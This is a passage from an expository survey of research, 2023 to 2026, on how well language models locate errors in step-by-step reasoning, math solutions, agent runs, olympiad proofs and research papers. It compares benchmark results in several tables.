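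This shows that the content of pretraining text can matter a great deal, but it is only indirect evidence about checking steps. The enriched set also contained more subgoals and backward reasoning, and the researchers told the rewriting model to include the habits they wanted. In Countdown, a model usually checks a result by comparing it with a known target, as when it notes that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. A model asked directly to check a written step has no such target to compare it with.

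The amounts of text in these experiments are tiny compared with pretraining. The smallest OLMo-2 model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and 8.3 million is roughly 0.0002% of that. Even if checking is rare, a full pretraining run probably contains more of it than these small sets do. The examples may therefore have taught the models when to use a checking ability they already partly had, and seem unlikely to have taught it from scratch. This would also fit the signs of errors that probes find in models' activity.

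### The claim with the least direct evidence

The claim that rarity causes the weakness has been tested the least directly of the three. None of these studies varied how much checking a model saw during pretraining and then measured how well it checked reasoning steps when asked directly.

An open model such as OLMo-2 would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on text with different numbers of checks, then ask each one to judge the same steps. They would have to separately vary the share of checks that find an error, because that share had a large effect in *Learning to Check*. They would also have to confirm that the models solved the problems equally well. If rarity is the cause, models that saw more checks should catch more errors without raising more false alarms, even when the share of checks that find an error stays the same.

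## How well models locate errors, from 2023 to 2026

In the first direct checks of 2023, GPT-3.5 missed 96% of the faulty grade-school solutions it read. Later tests use harder material, and most require the checker to name the first wrong step. They also differ in how much reasoning the checker can write before it answers. A model that finds an error after pages of reasoning may still miss it when it has to reply in one word, so a high score with long reasoning doesn't mean that one-word verdicts have improved.

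### Simple puzzles in 2023

Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake from 2,186 solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, doing arithmetic in several steps, and closing a sequence of brackets. The researchers chose puzzles that PaLM 2 did badly and whose mistakes can be recognized without special knowledge. In a solution that sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", the fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", although the final answer has all four words in the right order.

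A program marked most of the bracket solutions, and at least three people marked each of the remaining solutions. The annotators' agreement scores were between 0.979 and 0.998, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did far worse. The table shows how often each model named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, averaged over the five puzzles. Every prompt included three worked examples.

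| Checker | One answer for the whole solution | Yes or no for each step | Reasoning, then yes or no, for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.1% | 48.3% | Not tested |
| PaLM 2 | 17.1% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4% | 14.8% | 14.3% |

Only the last method let the model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The first required it to reply immediately with a step number or "No".

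GPT-3.5 was as lenient here as in the earlier tests. Tyen and colleagues also measured how well a verdict of "mistake" or "no mistake" predicted whether the final answer was wrong, using a weighted average of two F1 scores. On arithmetic, GPT-3.5's whole-solution verdicts scored 3.8 out of 100, compared with 3.9 for a checker that approved every solution.

Models rejected more of the solutions that had no mistake when they were asked about single steps, and more still when they wrote out their reasoning. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each request and each extra sentence of output gives the model another chance to report a mistake. In a solution that does contain an error, a false alarm at an earlier step also makes the model's answer wrong. The averages partly hide the increase in wrongly rejected solutions because few solutions were free of mistakes, such as 34 out of 300 in word sorting.

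This explanation doesn't fit every puzzle. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on puzzles about tracking objects, but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on puzzles about deducing an order from clues. False alarms can't have caused that fall, because the written reasoning made GPT-4 approve most of the solutions that had wrong answers. Its score for predicting wrong answers on the deduction puzzles was 24.0, which implies that it found a mistake in no more than about a fifth of those solutions.

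The researchers tested correction separately, using PaLM 2 and its own solutions. They discarded the first wrong step, gave the model up to eight attempts to write a different one, and let it finish the solution from there. This corrected the final answer in 18% to 44% of the wrong solutions, depending on the puzzle. Rewriting a randomly chosen step fixed 5% to 22%, so knowing the error's location made repairs roughly two to three times as likely. PaLM 2 still failed to repair most solutions, and it only had to write a different step, not recognize the error.

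Rewriting also made as many as 11% of the right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues ran a simulation in which they varied the accuracy of the error location. On most puzzles, the gains were larger than the losses once the location was correct about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4's average accuracy was below that range with each of the three methods.

### The same puzzles with reasoning models

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the puzzles to newer models, most of them reasoning models. The table compares their results for three models with two GPT-4 results from 2023. Qwen3-30B comes in an ordinary version ("Instruct") and a reasoning version ("Thinking").

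| Puzzle | GPT-4, one answer | GPT-4, reasoning on each step | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 41.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Brackets | 17.1% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Order from clues | 40.7% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 34.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

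On average, o3 located the first error or correctly found none in 84% of solutions, about twice GPT-4's 40%. But von Recum and colleagues compare o3, which reasons at length before it replies, with GPT-4 when it had to answer at once. The models also differ in training, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

On the object-tracking puzzle, GPT-4's 2023 score with written reasoning was within two points of o3's, so written reasoning could account for nearly all of the gap between o3 and GPT-4 without it. On the other four puzzles, GPT-4 stayed far behind o3 even with written reasoning.

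The two Qwen models are a closer match because they have the same size and design. The reasoning version did much better on brackets, clues and word sorting, but hardly better on arithmetic and tracking. It also had both different training and longer working, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Long working isn't enough by itself. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.0% on clues and 29.2% on word sorting, lower than GPT-4 scored when answering immediately.

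Word sorting remained the hardest puzzle for o3. Word-sorting solutions average about 12 steps, compared with 25 for brackets, where o3 scored 88.7%, so length doesn't explain the difficulty. The test has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of it in training.

### Competition mathematics

ProcessBench moved the task to 3,400 real mathematical solutions across four problem sets of increasing difficulty. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues has the model review each paragraph before naming the first wrong one, so all the prompted models could write out their reasoning before answering. The table's F1 scores count a faulty solution as caught only if the checker located the first error.

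| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o's score fell 26 points from the grade-school problems to the hardest olympiad set, while o1-mini's fell 11. GPT-4o could also write out its reasoning, so being able to do so can't explain the gap. The reasoning models probably made better use of their written reasoning.

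In one example, the problem is to find an angle *n* between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. A solution reduces 568° to 208° and then claims that cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*). QwQ's working first flags this identity as doubtful, then tests it with *θ* = 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2 and the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, so the identity is false, and QwQ correctly identifies the paragraph containing the error. A checker that had to reply immediately would have needed to recognize the false identity on sight.

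Even weak checkers locate errors better than guesses based on position. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a method that uses only a step's position can find the first error in about 19–23% of faulty ProcessBench solutions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, found it in 32–52%. This test used only faulty solutions and asked for the number of the first wrong step, so the models had little opportunity to accept a faulty solution as correct.

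Researchers were still using ProcessBench in November 2026, mostly to compare trained checkers. *GPRM* (2026), which introduces a trained checker, still lists GPT-4o's score of 61.9 as a baseline. Nobody seems to have published a ProcessBench score for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The test may have little left to measure in such models, because o1-mini already scored 87.9 in 2024 and the labels on the hardest problems are uncertain. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts all agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8%.

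Some researchers now rely on the newest models to produce such labels. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra read wrong solutions and mark every error it found. A second OpenAI model checked 48 of these marks and confirmed 42 (87.5%). It also accepted 33 of the 42 corrections that Astra proposed. The audit doesn't show how many errors Astra missed, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

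### Valid but unusual solutions

A checker can score well on ordinary solutions by recognizing what they look like. Mazdarani and Toxtli tested this in *Beyond the Answer Key* (August 2026) with equations of the form *ax* + *b* = *cx* + *d*. The usual way to solve 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5 is to subtract 2*x* from both sides, which gives 2*x* + 7 = −5, then 2*x* = −12 and *x* = −6. An unusual solution might start with the unnecessary but correct step of doubling both sides, which gives 8*x* + 14 = 4*x* − 10.

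Other unusual solutions multiply both sides by an expression containing *x*, or square both sides. These operations can introduce false answers, so the solutions then test each candidate in the original equation. A program confirmed every step using exact arithmetic. The researchers also made faulty versions, half of which reached the right answer despite a wrong step.

Three small open reasoning models had to judge the final answer, judge the working as a whole, and name the first wrong step. The table gives their verdicts on the working. The figures for faulty solutions and balanced accuracy are calculated from the published results.

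| Checker | Valid standard solutions accepted | Valid unusual solutions accepted | Faulty unusual solutions caught | Balanced accuracy, standard | Balanced accuracy, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 24% | 72% | 98% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 16% | 71% | 88% | 44% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92% | 15% | 88% | 95% | 51% |

All three models scored near chance on the unusual solutions. They rejected almost everything, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored near chance in 2023 by approving almost everything. The algebra is simple in both kinds of solution, so the models' success on the standard ones must have depended partly on the familiar form. Even when they rejected a faulty unusual solution, they seldom identified the step with the error. gpt-oss-20b did so about 24% of the time, compared with 98% for faulty standard solutions.

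The test doesn't show how well the models would do if they could write out their reasoning at length. The models had to reply in JSON, a strict data format, and Mazdarani and Toxtli don't specify whether the models could reason first. Malformed replies counted as wrong, but the researchers conclude that formatting alone doesn't explain the drop.

Voting over seven replies didn't solve the problem. When gpt-oss-20b checked valid but unusual solutions, the vote on its verdicts rejected the working in 81% of them, but a separate vote on the location of the error found no error in 96% of them. The replies that rejected a solution either disagreed about which step was wrong or contradicted themselves. Training on unusual solutions helped in some cases, but one version of Phi-4-Reasoning also learned to accept most faulty solutions.

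### Long runs by agents

When an AI agent fails, its first mistake can be one of hundreds of actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six strong models on failed runs. In software engineering tasks, the models identified the exact step of the first mistake in 7.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. In command-line tasks, the range was 22.7% to 32.3%, and GPT-5.5 did best.

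The models were much better at recognizing that a run contained an error than at locating it. The best F1 scores for recognizing faulty runs were 69.9 in software engineering and 88.2 on the command line. These scores use the ordinary definition of F1, which gives a checker a high score for flagging every run when most runs are faulty, so they aren't comparable with the scores on ProcessBench. But the gap fits the results for mathematical solutions in *Learning to Check*.

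Later models still often fail to locate errors. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45.2% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also missed about half. The best method that used only the structure of the run identified 21.1%. The models received each step cut to 1,500 characters and gave a single reply, so they may have lacked some evidence that a person would use.

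### Olympiad proofs

ProcessBench consists mostly of problems with a short final answer. Hard2Verify, from October 2025, covers proofs and other open-ended work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested separately how well checkers judged individual steps and how well they located the first error. To locate the error, the researchers either asked directly for the number of the first wrong step or asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no". The table's acceptance and catch rates are calculated from the published averages, assuming that each checker was more accurate on right steps than on wrong ones, as the paper's description implies.

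| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | First-error F1, asked directly | First-error F1, from step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 62% | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Weaker models are as lenient on this material as earlier models were. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but here it approved nine out of ten wrong steps. When asked directly for the first error, it located only about 1% of them. GPT-5 caught most wrong steps and raised few false alarms. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, so checking them may require some of that ability.

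Asking for a verdict on each step helped most of the stronger checkers locate errors. It hurt some weaker ones, including GPT-4.1, and the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Requiring these verdicts may make a capable model check more carefully, but it does little to help a model that can't follow the mathematics.

GPT-4.1 and Llama had little space to reason because the prompt for step verdicts, reproduced in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), called for one or two sentences of justification per step and no visible scratch work. The reasoning models could think at length before writing these sentences, and Pandit and colleagues ran them at their highest effort setting.

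Another experiment separates the effect of longer reasoning from that of training by changing only how long a model reasons. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's F1 score for step verdicts from 61.5 to 74.6, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 59.7 to 70.9. Longer reasoning therefore accounts for a substantial part of these models' success. By contrast, taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort replies barely helped the smaller model.

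The errors that checkers miss are often omissions. In one solution, Gemini claimed that two polynomials were identical but proved only that they agreed at a single point. In another, Claude divided a proof into cases and ignored one. Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps. Every written line could look reasonable, so the checker had to notice what was missing.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model wrote correctly with the share it judged correctly when checking its own solutions. The second share was higher on nearly every problem, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. The comparison sets a low standard, because a checker that approved every step would match the first share.

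The results give some support to the idea that models miss their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to find.

### Grading proofs in 2026

By 2026, models had become much better at writing proofs, but not all of them had become good at rejecting bad ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) had models judge proofs by other models and explain what was wrong. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's analysis was also sound. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the first two columns.

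| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 50.8% |

All five models scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but three of them still approved more than half of the invalid proofs. The ability to prove theorems doesn't explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more valid proofs than GPT-5.2 in both parts of the benchmark's proof-writing test, yet it rejected far fewer invalid ones. GPT-5.2 also rejected many more valid proofs, so the two had almost the same balanced accuracy. Much of the difference between them therefore seems to be in how strict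 they are. Researchers can change how strict smaller models are by altering their internal activity.

GPT-5.5 had the same combined score, 76.0, at its "high" and "extra high" reasoning settings, so the gains that the gpt-oss models made between low and high effort may not continue indefinitely.

Other graders did better on a smaller range of problems. For the 2026 USAMO, the American national olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an automated system gave almost every solution the same score as human graders. As individual graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made some significant errors and gave some models too much credit. The researchers also asked models to prove false statements, so that the error was in the request itself. Models usually claimed to have a proof instead of noticing that the statement was false. GPT-5.5 scored 72% on this test, and many other models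 scored below 20%.

Changing the prompt can reverse a model's verdict on a proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that human graders gave 1 point out of 7. With a short template, GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 2.94 points over 16 attempts. With a fuller template that included a marking scheme, it gave 7 points in all 16 attempts, so voting among them could not have corrected the grade. In a typical reply to the short template, it complained that a key inequality lacked a clear derivation, but in a typical reply to the fuller one, it called the same inequality "clear and valid".

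Newer models face similar trade-offs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) tested a structured procedure for grading research-level proofs on models from the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families. With GPT-6 Luna, the procedure reduced wrong approvals of proofs in ordinary language by a factor of up to 2.5. But the models also rejected more valid proofs, so overall agreement with human graders did not improve. For proofs that used computer code, the procedure reduced both kinds of mistake, and agreement with human graders rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

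### Errors in papers and research proofs

A reviewer of a research paper has to find an unknown number of errors in a text that may run to dozens of pages. The models in these tests write comments on the paper, so they have room to reason, but the researchers often count the errors found and not the false alarms.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, which suggests that they miss partly different errors. The seven that none found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Mathematical changes may be harder to spot. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), reviewing systems caught about 46–47% of planted changes to mathematical expressions. A system that kept a running summary of the paper did hardly better on these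 than a single plain request, although it found more errors in claims and arguments.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, as GPT-4o's results on grade-school solutions showed. One alternative is to test models on papers that their authors have retracted. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) did this with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, taken from 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science. The best earlier result was 21.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half with a single request. The paper concludes that such a check could have caught most of these errors before submission. But the catch rate doesn't show how many false alarms the check would raise. A recent model may also have learned of some of the retractions from its training text.

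*K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces MathErrataBench, another source of natural errors, which uses the corrections that mathematicians made in later versions of their own preprints. These errors should resemble the ones a reviewer needs to find, because the mathematicians missed them at first.

Models have also found errors that specialists missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated the main results of 50 papers from this leading journal into a formal language. After people had reviewed the translations, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them for mistakes at very high effort settings. In 11 cases, the models found mistakes in the translation. In seven others, the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers confirmed the findings by hand. A formal statement makes each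 assumption explicit, which may have made the gaps easier to see than in the papers' prose.

Test problems written by experts contain errors too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used AI to help review the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math questions. The review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. These totals don't show how many of the original flags were correct, but the human review didn't find that the models had overestimated the number of faulty problems.

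Reviews by the strongest models can still miss an error that invalidates a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the mathematician Q. Tang's attempt to prove that two ways of constructing a basis give the same result. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, a checking system built on frontier models, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

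The same paper reports that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. For another manuscript, a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often OSVerify or the models it outperformed catch errors. They do show that a favorable review, even a repeated one, is weak evidence that a research proof is sound.

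Models can also expose errors without reading the faulty solution. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, who supplied the answers. GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and write and run programs, got 49 right. It initially seemed to have failed several more, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

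Astra was solving the problems rather than checking the experts' work, so this result doesn't show how it would have judged their solutions if asked directly. The procedure is closer to regenerate-and-compare, with people making the comparison. Like that method, it can't reveal mistakes that Astra and an expert shared. Some of the experts had used AI tools for their solutions, which may have made shared mistakes more likely.
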